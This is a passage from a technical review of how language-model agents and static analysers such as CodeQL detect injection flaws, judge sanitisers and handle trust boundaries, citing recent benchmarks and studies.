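The models still lead because they find more flaws, but the gap between the best scanner and the best model shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10. Snyk Code, which uses machine learning alongside conventional analysis, and GPT-4.1 have the same precision. All the models named the right file but gave the wrong lines, and Gnieciak and Szandala leniently accepted those reports as correct. Some of the models' false alarms were about libraries they called outdated, although the project used the latest version.

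*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much larger programs. It tested whether agents could find one known flaw in each of four plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. Two of the plugins had more than 300,000 lines of PHP code. The maintainers had disclosed all four flaws in September and October 2025, probably after the models' training data ended. Six models examined each plugin three times with each of five prompts, producing 360 reports.

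| Known flaw | Found by at least one model | Found by free Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Yes | No |
| SQL injection | Yes | No |
| Remote code execution | Yes | No |
| Stored cross-site scripting | No | No |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the known flaw in 63% of its 60 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 found it in 47% or 48% of attempts, and two Qwen models in 35% and 37%. No model ever found the cross-site scripting flaw, so a model that found the other three every time would have scored 75%. Results often changed when Neef and colleagues repeated a run. Prompts that named the correct flaw class generally worked better than open-ended ones, while longer and more detailed instructions made little difference.

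The plugin with the undetected flaw escapes a value for display, then rewrites the escaped text with a search-and-replace pattern, which can undo the protection. According to their reasoning logs, the models that examined this code saw the escaping function and concluded that the output was safe. Other models may have ignored the affected feature because it is off by default. A rule that treats every call to the escaping function as a sanitiser would also miss the flaw.

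Free Semgrep reported 19 other issues in the four plugins but none of the known flaws. This is a weak test of rules in general, because the free edition can't follow data between files and Neef and colleagues used only three standard rule sets. They acknowledge that better rules might have found more. They also didn't run CodeQL or a commercial analyser.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because Semgrep measured precision and Neef and colleagues measured recall. An agent can find most of the known flaws and still raise many false alarms. The WordPress reports contain more than 1,600 findings, and the detection rates imply that about 170 of them, roughly one in ten, described the known flaw. Neef and colleagues didn't have time to check the others, so their agents' precision could have been close to the 14% that Semgrep measured for Claude Code, or much higher.

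The proportion of vulnerable code differs as well. The C# projects contain a flaw about every 670 characters, so even a report based on little analysis has a good chance of being right. The applications in Semgrep's study were popular and actively maintained, and their frameworks usually build SQL queries safely. If they contained few SQL injection flaws, precision would have been low even for an agent that rarely misjudged a query.

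An agent working through a large application can't fit all the code it reads into its context, so it has to compress what it read earlier. Semgrep suspects that this loses function names and file paths, and with them the connection between a source and a sink. The C# study removed this problem by fitting each project into one prompt, and ABSENTIA reduces it by giving each agent a single handler to examine.

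The WordPress study used newer models than Semgrep did, which explains part of the difference between their results. Model age doesn't explain the C# results, because GPT-4.1 scored well on tiny projects even though it came out in the same period as the models Semgrep tested.

*Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models can follow data. It looks for leaks of private data from Android applications, in which the source is something like the phone's location and the sink is a network connection or a log. Here the concern is data leaving the application rather than entering it, as in injection, but the tracing problem is the same. The researchers gave an agent tools for reading compiled applications and compared it with FlowDroid on 190 small test cases. To limit random errors, they kept only flows that the agent reported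 in most of its runs.

With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the agent had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.83 and 0.42 for FlowDroid. The agent did especially well where an analyser can't easily tell which code will run next. On flows between components of an application, its F1 score was 0.95, against 0.17 for FlowDroid. On implicit flows, it scored 0.94 and FlowDroid scored zero, although taint analysers often leave these out on purpose. Both scored zero on cases involving unreachable code, and FlowDroid did better on code that an application loads while running.

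The comparison favours the agent somewhat, because Miazzo and colleagues used FlowDroid's default settings and left out extensions that handle communication between components. They therefore added the agent's sources and sinks to FlowDroid's lists before testing both on five real applications. The agent reported 17 flows that FlowDroid didn't, and manual inspection confirmed 16 of them. It also missed several flows that FlowDroid reported, so an agent and an analyser don't find the same flows. Current models can evidently trace data through difficult code, and Semgrep's 2025 diagnosis now seems out of date.

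Neither approach is precise when applied to whole projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on 265 known flaws in Java, C and C++. The Java flaws included path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and code injection, and the C and C++ flaws were memory-handling errors. The general-purpose agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, had the highest recall.

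Li, Jiang and colleagues then ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects. Of the 6,442 warnings they sampled, 5,896 (92%) were false. Tools with more warnings in the sample count for more in that figure, and the best result for Java was 32% false. These figures are estimates, because a model did most of the labelling and people checked only samples of its work. Some model-based tools were also slow and expensive. The highest cost for one project was $1,248 and the longest run took more than three days, both with models that are now old.

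About 63% of the false warnings arose because a tool misjudged the role of some point in the program, for example by treating a harmless function as a source or a sink. Another 15% arose because the tool lost context between functions. A possible remedy is to give tools more accurate descriptions of library functions. Li, Jiang and colleagues also found that these descriptions were incomplete in both rule-based and model-based tools, and that accurate descriptions for a particular project improved detection substantially.

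### Letting a model write the lists

A taint analyser can keep track of data through a million lines of code, but it depends on lists of the functions that introduce untrusted data, sanitise it or use it in risky ways. Language models are trained on code that uses many libraries, so they can often identify what an unfamiliar function does. Several systems therefore use a model to write the lists and an analyser to trace the data.

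IRIS does this in four steps:

1. CodeQL collects the library functions that a project calls, along with the parameters of the project's own public functions.
2. A language model labels each one as a source, a sink or neither, for one class of flaw at a time. For the project's own functions, the model also sees documentation that explains the project's purpose.
3. IRIS converts the labels into CodeQL's format, and CodeQL searches for paths from the sources to the sinks.
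4. The model reads each path with the surrounding code and discards those that look like false alarms.

Li, Dutta and Naik illustrate the process with a disclosed flaw in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. The library places a user's text in an error message and passes the message to a validation function, which interprets parts of it as code. CodeQL missed the flaw because its lists, which covered more than 360 Java library modules, lacked the necessary source and sink. The model in IRIS labelled both correctly, and CodeQL then found eight paths. The model discarded five false ones and kept the real flaw.

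In 2024, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of the 120 disclosed flaws mentioned earlier, one in each of 120 Java projects, while CodeQL found 27. Their false alarm rates were similar, with an average of 85% of alerts false for IRIS and 90% for CodeQL. IRIS also found four previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of 30 projects. These figures are now dated, because GPT-4 is an old model and the *IRIS* project page lists a second version from July 2025 that covers seven more classes of weakness.

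IRIS had the opposite effect on the OWASP Java benchmark. Its false-positive rate was much lower than CodeQL's (0.20 against 0.51), but it missed 36% of the flaws, while CodeQL missed almost none. CodeQL already recognised the sources and sinks, so longer lists of them could hardly help, and the model's filtering probably threw out real flaws along with false alarms. IRIS is therefore most useful on projects with unfamiliar libraries, where the main obstacle is entries missing from those lists.

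IRIS doesn't ask the model to identify sanitisers because, Li, Dutta and Naik reason, these typically don't vary for the four classes of flaw they studied. But many projects have their own cleaning functions, like `tidy` in the price-list example. IRIS depends on the final filtering step to recognise those, and a mistake there can hide a real flaw.

Other systems give the model more of the work. *Less Is More* (2026) describes QLCoder, in which an agent writes complete CodeQL queries instead of filling in lists. All its queries compiled, and 53.4% succeeded on a set of known Java flaws. QLCoder performed worse when the agent could compile and run queries without restriction, because the agent did so too often. *Less Is More* cites this as evidence for limiting the model's role, but notes that none of the systems it reviews had been tested with different levels of model involvement under controlled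 conditions.

*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) describes AdaTaint, a similar system for C and C++. A model classifies functions as sources, sinks or neither, using their names, comments and revision history. The system prompts the model with several versions of the question and takes the majority answer. An analyser traces the data, and a separately trained classifier filters the alerts. Lin reports 84.3% precision and 75.4% recall on two collections of test programs, slightly above the 81.2% and 74.8% given for IRIS.

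These figures deserve little weight. Lin's tables and text are inconsistent about how much each component contributes. Removing the model's source and sink labels lowers recall by about 8 percentage points in one place and by 14% in another, and the two figures don't match whether the 14% is read as an absolute or a relative drop. Lin also doesn't explain why recall without the labels is lower than the plain analyser's. Lin claims an improvement over CodeQL in the abstract, but the results table has no entry for CodeQL. One of the two test collections covers memory, concurrency and arithmetic errors, so the results provide little evidence about injection in web applications.

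A more basic difficulty with all these systems is that a model's mistake in a list can silently hide a flaw. Kishor and colleagues address part of this problem with their checker for taint summaries. In their main example, a Go function receives a web request and a logger, and the agent's summary states that data can pass from the request to the logger. The checker lists every flow that the summary leaves out and tries to prove that none of them can happen:

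| Flow missing from the summary | How the checker rules it out |
|---|---|
| From the request to the returned value | The function only ever returns fixed values |
| From the logger to the returned value | The function only ever returns fixed values |
| From the logger to the request | The function that does the logging never modifies the request |

The last proof takes an extra step because the checker can't complete it from the main function alone. The checker works out what would have to be true of each function that the main one calls, then checks those functions in turn. It doesn't need to trace taint through the complicated code that parses the request, because the proof holds whatever flows from the request to the parsed result.

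A summary that says every input can reach every output passes automatically, because there is nothing to disprove, but it may cause false alarms. The agent chose this summary for more than 2,000 of the 2,535 methods in the experiment, so the 93% success rate involved less difficult proof than it might suggest. Even so, the summaries added no false alarms in the tests. The checker couldn't confirm the agent's summaries for 118 methods, all in the largest codebase. The agent gave up on these methods, although it could have used the checker to correct its work.

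The practical gain was speed. On three of the six codebases, the ordinary taint analysis had not finished after 30 minutes. With the summaries, it finished in 17 seconds to three and a half minutes, including checking time. The agent took 4 to 12 minutes to write the summaries for each codebase, and developers would have to repeat the check only when the code changed.

Kishor and colleagues' proofs cover where data can go, but not whether the list of sources and sinks is complete or whether a function makes its input safe.

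## Whether a sanitiser protects the place where the data is used

A taint analyser doesn't test whether the sanitisers on its list work, and *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (2025) also takes such lists as given. Even a sanitiser that works as documented can leave a program unsafe, because safety depends on where the program uses the data and what happens to it on the way. OpenAI argues that the hardest vulnerabilities usually arise when code appears to enforce a check, but the check doesn't guarantee what the rest of the system relies on. OpenAI gives no counts to support "usually", but researchers have described such failures for many years.

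### How a real check can fail

Suppose the price-list site displays item names that suppliers type in. It passes each name through `escape_html`, which replaces angle brackets, ampersands and quotation marks with codes that a browser displays as ordinary characters. Whether this makes the name safe to display depends on its context, meaning the part of the page where it appears.

| Where the page puts the name | What interprets it | Is `escape_html` enough? |
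|---|---|---|
| In ordinary text | The browser's HTML parser | Yes |
| In an attribute inside quotation marks | The HTML parser | Yes, if the function covers that kind of quotation mark |
| In an attribute that holds a script, such as a button's `onclick` | The HTML parser, then JavaScript | No |
| In a script block | JavaScript | No, because JavaScript has special characters of its own |

The `onclick` case fails because the browser decodes the attribute as HTML before it runs the script, which turns the codes back into the original characters. The site has to encode the name for JavaScript first and HTML second, because the browser decodes in the reverse order. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws* (2018) lists both mistakes, using a sanitiser that doesn't suit the context and running sanitisers in the wrong order.

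These mistakes are harder for tools to detect than a missing sanitiser. According to *Database Traffic Interception for Graybox Detection of Stored and Context-Sensitive XSS* (2020), a tool can detect a missing sanitiser by checking whether its test input comes back unchanged in the page. If the application alters the input, the tool must recognise the altered text and decide whether the encoding is sufficient for the context where it appears. Later code can also undo a correct encoding, as in the WordPress plugin whose cross-site scripting flaw all six models missed.

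Some checks cover only part of the input or apply only some of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, give an example in C that looks roughly like this in Python:

```python
def limit_rows(strict, n):
    if strict and n > MAX_ROWS:
        n = MAX_ROWS
    return n
```

`limit_rows` limits `n` only when `strict` is on. An analyser that treats every call as a sanitiser will miss the flaw when `strict` is off, and one that ignores the function will raise a false alarm when `strict` is on. An analyser has to track the range of `n` separately on each path through the function to get both cases right.

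A check can also fail because it parses the data differently from the code that uses it. For example, a check against an allowlist (a list of approved values) may extract the name of an approved site from a malformed web address, while a browser extracts the name of another site.

### A redirect address checked before decoding

OpenAI illustrates the problem with an application that redirects visitors to an address taken from the request. The application checks the address against an allowlist written as a regular expression (a pattern describing which strings to accept). It then URL-decodes the address, which turns codes beginning with a percent sign into the characters they stand for. If an unapproved address gets through, the site has an open redirect, which lets an attacker send people a link to a trusted site that takes them somewhere else.

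Here is the example in code, followed by a version with the two steps in the right order:

```python
def redirect_checked_early(request):
    url = request.json["redirect_url"]
    if not ALLOWED.fullmatch(url):
        return error(400)
    return redirect(url_decode(url))

def redirect_checked_late(request):
    url = url_decode(request.json["redirect_url"])
    if not ALLOWED.fullmatch(url):
        return error(400)
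    return redirect(url)
```

A taint rule can find the route from the request to the redirect in both versions. What it reports depends on whether its author listed the allowlist check as a sanitiser:

| Rule | Checked before decoding | Checked after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the check as a sanitiser | No report | No report |
| Doesn't list the check | Report | Report |

Either way, the result is the same for both versions, so it provides no information about the order. The unanswered question is whether the check still restricts the address after decoding. Let c(x) mean that the check accepts the string x, let d(x) be the decoded string, and let s(y) be the site that a browser visits when given the address y. If G is the set of approved sites, the early check is adequate when, for every x:

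c(x) ⇒ s(d(x)) ∈ G

A well-written allowlist guarantees only that c(x) ⇒ s(x) ∈ G, which concerns the address before decoding. The two conditions are equivalent if decoding never changes an accepted address. Checking before decoding is therefore harmless if the regular expression rejects every percent sign, but may be dangerous if it doesn't. Judging whether the check is safe requires knowing both the order of the steps and what the regular expression accepts.

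Express, a widely used web framework for Node.js, had a similar flaw. According to *CVE-2024-29041 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Express encoded the redirect address after the application had checked it and before sending it to the browser, so malformed addresses could get past a properly implemented allowlist. The later step here was an encoder rather than a decoder, and it was in the framework, so a reviewer who read only the application's code would have seen a sound check followed by an ordinary redirect. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 4.19.2 and 5.0.0-beta.3.

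### Putting context and order into rules

An expert can write a rule for the order of the allowlist check and `url_decode`. If the rule lists the check as a sanitiser and `url_decode` as a new source of untrusted data, the analyser reports code that checks before decoding and accepts code that checks after. But it reports a check before decoding even if the check's regular expression rejects percent signs, and it can't detect a regular expression that admits the wrong sites.

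Researchers have encoded larger parts of the problem, especially for web pages. The survey *Twenty-two years since revealing cross-site scripting attacks* (2022) describes a templating system that parses each page template and labels its variables with the contexts in which they appear. The system uses these labels, which work like types in a programming language, to choose a sanitiser for each position automatically. *DjangoChecker* (2020) combines taint tracking with server-side parsing to look for sanitisers that don't match their context.

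Other work analyses the sanitiser itself. *Certified Symbolic Finite Transducers* (2025) formalises a type of machine that reads one string and writes another, and cites BEK, a sanitiser analysis from 2011. If a sanitiser can be written as such a machine, an analyser can work out which strings it can produce and check whether any are dangerous. It can also combine two such machines to check whether the order in which the sanitisers run matters. This analysis works out the sanitiser's behaviour mathematically, whereas a taint rule only checks whether its name is on a list, but somebody still has to define which outputs are dangerous in each context.

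Those definitions can be wrong too. *Towards More Security in Data Exchange* (2015) derives encoders from the grammar of the output language, so that each context has its own encoder. An early version of its HTML encoding table had a cross-site scripting flaw, which a colleague found, according to the acknowledgements.

These methods work best when a standard defines the contexts, as it does for HTML. They are harder to apply to application-specific checks, which Liu and colleagues describe as diverse and dependent on what each function does. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) documents the opposite mistake, in which rules raise alarms about checks that work.

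### Reading the code and testing it

To judge the redirect, a reviewer has to work out what the check is meant to guarantee, follow that guarantee through every later step, and look for an input that breaks it. OpenAI describes an agent that does some of this by reading and some with tools:

| Task | In the redirect example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the guarantee | Visitors should reach only approved sites | Reading the code and comments |
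| Follow it through the program | The check, the decoder, the framework and the browser each interpret the address | Reading, with a solver for difficult conditions |
| Try to break it | Search for an accepted address that leads to another site | Running a small test that the model writes |

No tool can infer the guarantee from the regular expression alone, because what the developer wrote may not be what they intended. A model can also use function names, comments and other code in the repository, although OpenAI notes that its model doesn't necessarily treat a comment as proof that the code is safe.

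Following the guarantee means working out how each step affects it. *VULSOLVER* (2025) describes a system in which a model does this one call at a time. For each function on the path, the model writes the conditions that the inputs must meet for execution to reach the next function. It then writes the conditions that must hold at the sink for the flaw to occur. The flaw is real only if some input meets all of these conditions.

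OpenAI gives its agent a solver called z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. OpenAI says the solver is especially useful for problems such as integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space allotted to it. It may be less useful for the redirect. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) notes that such solvers often fail on string operations and regular expressions, and reports that three earlier analysis tools ran out of time on these constraints.

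Running the code avoids that difficulty. A test can pass many generated addresses through the real check and decoder and record where the accepted ones lead. Ni and colleagues' agent runs a package and observes the effects to test suspected flaws. It confirmed 84% of the flaws in public benchmarks of JavaScript packages, while earlier program analysis tools confirmed less than 22%. The benchmarks cover command injection, path traversal and similar flaws in general, so the figure doesn't measure how well the agent identifies faulty sanitisers.

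A successful test is much stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. If the check accepts even one address that leads to an unapproved site, that proves it is inadequate, but another address might still get through after a thousand harmless ones. OpenAI's *FAQ* for the product states that a finding the agent can't reproduce stays in the results as "unvalidated", with a record of what the agent tried.

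The test may also be wrong, since a model wrote it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the set-up code for an analysis and a conventional analyser decides whether the flaw exists. The system checks that the set-up allows each untrusted number its full range, because a model might restrict the number to values that seem plausible. It also checks that the analyser reaches the suspected operation. If either check still fails after an attempted repair, the system leaves the warning unresolved.

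### How well models judge sanitisers

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure this judgement directly, and those that do use small samples, older models or both.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested models on analyser warnings about the Linux kernel. When they simply asked a model whether a warning was real, it often took the presence of a check as evidence of safety without working out whether the check was effective. Many static analysers similarly discard any path that contains a check. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that review scanner findings, tells the agents not to treat validation or sanitisation as proof of safety and to look for wrong order and partial coverage.

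BugLens, a system by Li, Zhang and colleagues, makes the model proceed more carefully. It first has the model ignore every check and assume that an attacker controls the value completely. If the result would still be harmless, the system drops the warning. Otherwise, the model collects the checks between the source and the dangerous operation, and records when each one applies and what limit it imposes. For `limit_rows`, the model would record that the limit applies only when `strict` is on, so `n` is unrestricted when `strict` is off.

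With this procedure, precision rose from 0.10 to 0.72, and BugLens kept four warnings that people had wrongly dismissed in an earlier manual review. Better judgement of checks explains only part of the gain. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the model could discard 61% of the reported bugs without examining any check, because the operations involved were harmless in themselves.

The most direct measurement comes from Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*. They used 42 Java functions from a SQL injection benchmark and 16 input-validation practices recommended by OWASP. Experts recorded whether each function followed, broke or did not need each practice. Five models then made the same judgements under four kinds of prompt.

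| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The practice and the function | 0.89 |
| The same, with related weaknesses and short examples of violations | 0.93 |
| The same as the first, with the code of every function it calls | 0.75 |
| The same as the first, with explicit criteria for each practice | 0.90 |

Adding the code of the called functions lowered the score of every model that could process the longer prompt, even though a sanitiser is often in a separate function. Yarotskyi and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant code. An agent that chooses which functions to open might avoid the problem, but they didn't test one.

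Several models noticed a validation check but didn't establish whether the function stopped when the check failed. On a practice about controls for hazardous characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.23. With explicit criteria, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose to 0.53. But when the criteria for allowlists were strict, models failed to recognise valid checks written in an unexpected way.

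One of the 16 practices is to validate data after decoding it, though this study applies it to character encodings rather than web addresses. GPT-4.1-mini's score on this practice rose from about 0.46 to 1.00 when it was given explicit criteria. With those criteria, the model had to look for an encoding specified in the function itself and no longer had to infer how the whole application was configured, so the improvement reflects an easier task as well as clearer instructions.

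Snyk, a company that sells a static analyser, reports much worse results. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. Four of the configurations never reported the improper sanitisation that Snyk's analyser had found, and the fifth reported it 20% of the time. All five reported the open redirects every time. These percentages are uncertain because the test has only 44 reference findings spread over 17 classes of flaw. The reference findings also come from Snyk's product, so the test measures agreement with that product rather than accuracy.

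Evidence from broader tests is less direct. *Beyond True or False* (2026) examines the explanations that ten models gave for their verdicts and finds pervasive failures in tracking taint and solving constraints. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) includes misjudged sanitisation and trust boundaries among its categories of reasoning error. It also tests whether models can tell vulnerable C and C++ functions from their repaired versions. One model, trained to distinguish vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the repaired ones. The study trained only small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the agents now in use.

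None of these studies tests a current agent on matched pairs of working and broken sanitisers from real web applications. Such a test would show whether the agent can distinguish `redirect_checked_early` from `redirect_checked_late`, and whether it can recognise when the difference is harmless.

### Starting from a scanner's findings

An agent could use a static analyser to find the flows and then judge the sanitisers on each one. OpenAI gives three reasons for not building its product this way:

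- The agent may concentrate on the code that the analyser flagged and miss flaws that the analyser can't describe.
- The findings contain assumptions about sanitisers and trust boundaries. An agent may set out to confirm or dismiss each finding instead of investigating the code afresh.
- If the agent starts from another tool's results, OpenAI can't easily tell which flaws the agent found by itself, which makes the agent harder to evaluate and improve.

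The redirect example supports the concern about narrow searches. If a rule lists the allowlist check as a sanitiser, it produces no finding, so an agent that only reviewed findings would never look at the handler. The difficulty of evaluation matters more to OpenAI than to its customers, who want the flaws found regardless of which tool finds them.

OpenAI accepts that existing findings can help with narrow, known classes of flaw and calls SAST tools "still very important". In its FAQ, OpenAI says the agent complements such tools and doesn't replace them. The post gives an argument and examples, but doesn't compare the agent with and without a scanner's report.

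Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, provide such a comparison for a different system and a different kind of flaw. Their system, SAILOR, looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs. CodeQL identifies suspicious locations, and a model writes a small program to exercise each one. A symbolic execution engine, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that cause an error, then searches for a failure. Finally, SAILOR runs those values against the original code and counts only the errors that recur there. The researchers tested it and several alternatives on ten projects:

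| Method | Model | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SAILOR | GPT-5 | 379 |
| SAILOR without CodeQL | GPT-5 | 31 |
| An agent with access to the whole project | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 |
| A model reading one file at a time | GPT-5 | 5 |
| A model reviewing CodeQL's raw findings for each file | GPT-5 | 2 |

Starting from a scanner's findings helped greatly when the system turned each one into a target for testing. It didn't help when a model only reviewed the findings, which is closer to the arrangement OpenAI warns against. However, the difference between two flaws and five is too small to show that the findings did harm.

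Some results also suggest the narrowing that OpenAI describes. In libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, SAILOR confirmed 20 flaws without CodeQL and 11 with it. SAILOR found no flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library, because its test programs failed to compile, while the Opus agent found five.

These results may not carry over to sanitisers. A standard tool can unambiguously detect a memory error when the program runs. A redirect to the wrong site causes no crash, so a test can detect it only if a person or a model has first worked out which sites the application should allow.

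## Judging an alert by who controls the data and who may run the code

A path from a request to a dangerous operation can be harmless even without a sanitiser. The only people who can send the request may already be entitled to perform the operation, or the code may belong to a test that outsiders never reach. A taint rule still reports these paths because it lists which functions read input but not who supplies it.

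Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, measured how many of CodeQL's false alarms come from missing context of this kind. They ran 124 Java security queries on 167 program versions from 110 projects, each version containing a known flaw. They then reviewed by hand 50 false alarms from each of the ten queries that produced the most.

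| Cause of the false alarm | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed constraint or sanitisation | 183 (36.6%) | An earlier check limits the value |
| Harmless execution context | 147 (29.4%) | Apache Tika joins strings into SQL, but in an offline evaluation tool |
| Unmodelled trust boundary | 138 (27.6%) | Only administrators can send the request |
| Imprecise tracking of locks | 25 (5.0%) | Apache RocketMQ releases a lock in a cleanup block that CodeQL misjudges |
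| Misjudged operation | 7 (1.4%) | Apache NiFi writes bytes to an internal stream, and CodeQL takes it for a web page |

The second and third rows make up 57% of the sample. In those cases CodeQL usually traced the data correctly, and the alarm was false because of where the code runs, who controls the value or who can see the output.

The percentages describe the sample, not CodeQL's output as a whole, because each query contributed 50 alarms regardless of how many it raised. The query for log injection, in which user input can forge entries in a log, raised 60% of the false alarms but supplied only 10% of the sample. Causes also differed between queries. Existing validation accounted for 24 of the 50 path traversal alarms, while privileged users accounted for 22 of the 50 log injection alarms.

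Despite its many false alarms, CodeQL reported only 7 (8.6%) of the 81 known flaws that the ten queries could in principle have found. It found 5 of 52 path traversal flaws, 2 of 24 cross-site scripting flaws and none of the other five. Sajadi and colleagues chose these queries for their false alarms, so the figure may understate the recall of CodeQL's other queries.

### Two alerts that the reviewers dismissed

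Apache Jena is a database system whose server, Fuseki, lets users manage datasets over the web. CodeQL warned that a name from a request reaches a function that deletes a directory and everything in it. In simplified Python, the code does this:

```python
def delete_dataset(request):
    name = canonical(request.item_name)
    if not registry.contains(name):
        return error(404)
    registry.remove(name)
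    path = DATABASE_ROOT / name.removeprefix("/")
    if path.exists() and not path.is_symlink():
        delete_all(path)
```

The caller can choose among datasets already registered on the server, but can't supply an arbitrary path. The last check stops the program from deleting through a symbolic link, a file that points to another file or directory. CodeQL raised a false alarm because it doesn't treat a lookup in Jena's registry as a constraint on the name.

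This verdict depends on the registry containing only safe names, so a reviewer should also check how names get into it. *CVE-2025-49656* (Seaborne, 2025) describes a flaw in Jena that let administrators create database files outside the server's own area. The notice covers the creation of files, not their deletion, so it doesn't overturn the verdict, but it does show that the code for creating datasets needs its own review.

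The second alert comes from Apache Kylin, a data analysis system. A request supplies the name of an account in Kerberos, a network login system, and Kylin uses that name to build a file path:

```python
@requires("system administrator, or administrator of this project")
def update_project_login(project, request):
    check_and_replace(project, request.principal)
    target = SERVER_CONFIG_DIR / (request.principal + KEYTAB_SUFFIX)
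    copy_file(temporary_file, target)
```

Sajadi and colleagues agree that the request influences the path, but they call the alert false because only administrators can run the function, so untrusted users can't reach it. That conclusion depends on a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and what each party is trusted to do.

The dependence is easier to see in symbols. Let C be the set of people who can control the value, and let E be the set of people entitled to cause the effect it has. The alert describes a real flaw if somebody belongs to C but not to E:

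C \ E ≠ ∅

For the Kylin function, C contains system administrators and project administrators. The threat model determines E.

| Threat model | Who may change the server's files (E) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation trusts all administrators equally | System and project administrators | False alarm |
| Different teams or customers administer their own projects | System administrators only | Possible flaw |

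The second model is realistic for a shared server. Apache Kylin's *Data Access Control* describes project administration as a permission within one project, separate from the system administrator's role. The file in this example, however, goes into a configuration directory for the whole server. Even under the second model, the flow is only a possible flaw, because `check_and_replace` might reject dangerous names.

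Kylin's maintainers have treated an administrator-only flow as a vulnerability. In *CVE-2025-30067*, Yang (2025) announced a different flaw, which let someone with system or project administration rights run code on the server. Yang rated its severity as low and reassured users whose administrator accounts are well protected. The flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-30067* (2025), includes a score of 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high.

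Official records can disagree about what privileges an attacker needs. For the Jena flaw, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-49656* (2025) includes a score of 7.5 that assumes the attacker needs no privileges. JVN (2025), a Japanese vulnerability database, gives a score of 2.7 that assumes high privileges, yet its description refers to an unauthenticated attacker. The two scores also rate the damage differently, so privileges explain only part of the gap. These disagreements carry over into tools that learn from such records and into evaluations that grade tools against them.

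### Writing the context into queries

Sajadi and colleagues then changed the ten queries to suppress the patterns they had found. The refined queries removed 409 of the 500 reviewed false alarms (81.8%), but only 3,158 of 20,000 results in the full set (15.8%). The researchers describe the 20,000 results as paths and locations, but that total is much closer to their count of false alerts (19,456) than to their count of paths and locations (52,024).

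The refinements that carried over best describe the shape of code:

| What the refinement looks for | Reviewed alarms removed | Results removed in the full set |
|---|---|---|
| A request that only selects a route through the program | 32 of 50 (64%) | 347 of 643 (54%) |
| A lock released in a cleanup block | 20 of 25 (80%) | 188 of 383 (49%) |
| Test, example or generated code | 87 of 112 (78%) | 1,620 of 20,000 (8.1%) |
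| A privileged user | 111 of 126 (88%) | 526 of 19,154 (2.7%) |
| A value from a trusted origin | 65 of 76 (86%) | 201 of 19,154 (1.0%) |

The query for privileged users removed only 2.7% of the results, and a shortage of results with that cause can't explain the low figure. Privileged users accounted for 44% of the log injection sample, and log injection dominates the full set, so a query that recognised them in general should have removed roughly a quarter of the results. For other causes, a low figure in the last column could mean that few results have that cause.

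The reason for the shortfall is visible in the published code. The refinement suppresses alerts inside a built-in list of classes and methods that the reviewers had already examined, so it cannot recognise an administrator check in another project.

A more general query could look for the annotation that restricts the Kylin function to administrators. It would show that a check exists and which roles it admits, but somebody would still have to decide whether those roles should have access to the server's files. Once a team has decided, it is worth writing the decision into a rule, because the analyser can then apply it in every scan with little extra work. But the rule will keep applying that decision after circumstances change, for example when a company starts letting customers administer their own projects.

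Suppressing alerts also hid some real flaws. CodeQL had originally reported 56 paths that matched known flaws, and the refined queries kept 49 of them. The abstract's "7 out of 8" is this proportion, not a count of flaws. The refinement for test code removed some of the other seven paths, and overlapping refinements for trusted values and validation removed the rest.

Coding agents might take over adapting queries to each project. Sajadi and colleagues gave two agents 50 new false alarms and asked them to change the query so that it no longer raised each one. The researchers forbade solutions that merely named the file, line or project. In half the runs, the agent also received the relevant refinement as a template.

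| Agent | Working queries without a template | Working queries with a template |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 14 of 50 (28%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 14 of 50 (28%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

The introduction mentions only the 56%. A query counted as working if it compiled and removed the alarm. Most attempts without a template failed because the query didn't compile. At least 90% of the queries written with a template compiled, so the remaining failures were mostly queries that ran but still raised the alarm. For log injection, where the cause was often a privileged user, each agent succeeded once in five attempts even with a template. The study's plan included checking whether the agents' queries hid known flaws, but its results section gives no figures for this, so the success rates may overstate how well the agents did.

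### Asking a model about each alert

The alternative is to leave the query alone and have a model judge its alerts. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, describe a system that does this in five steps:

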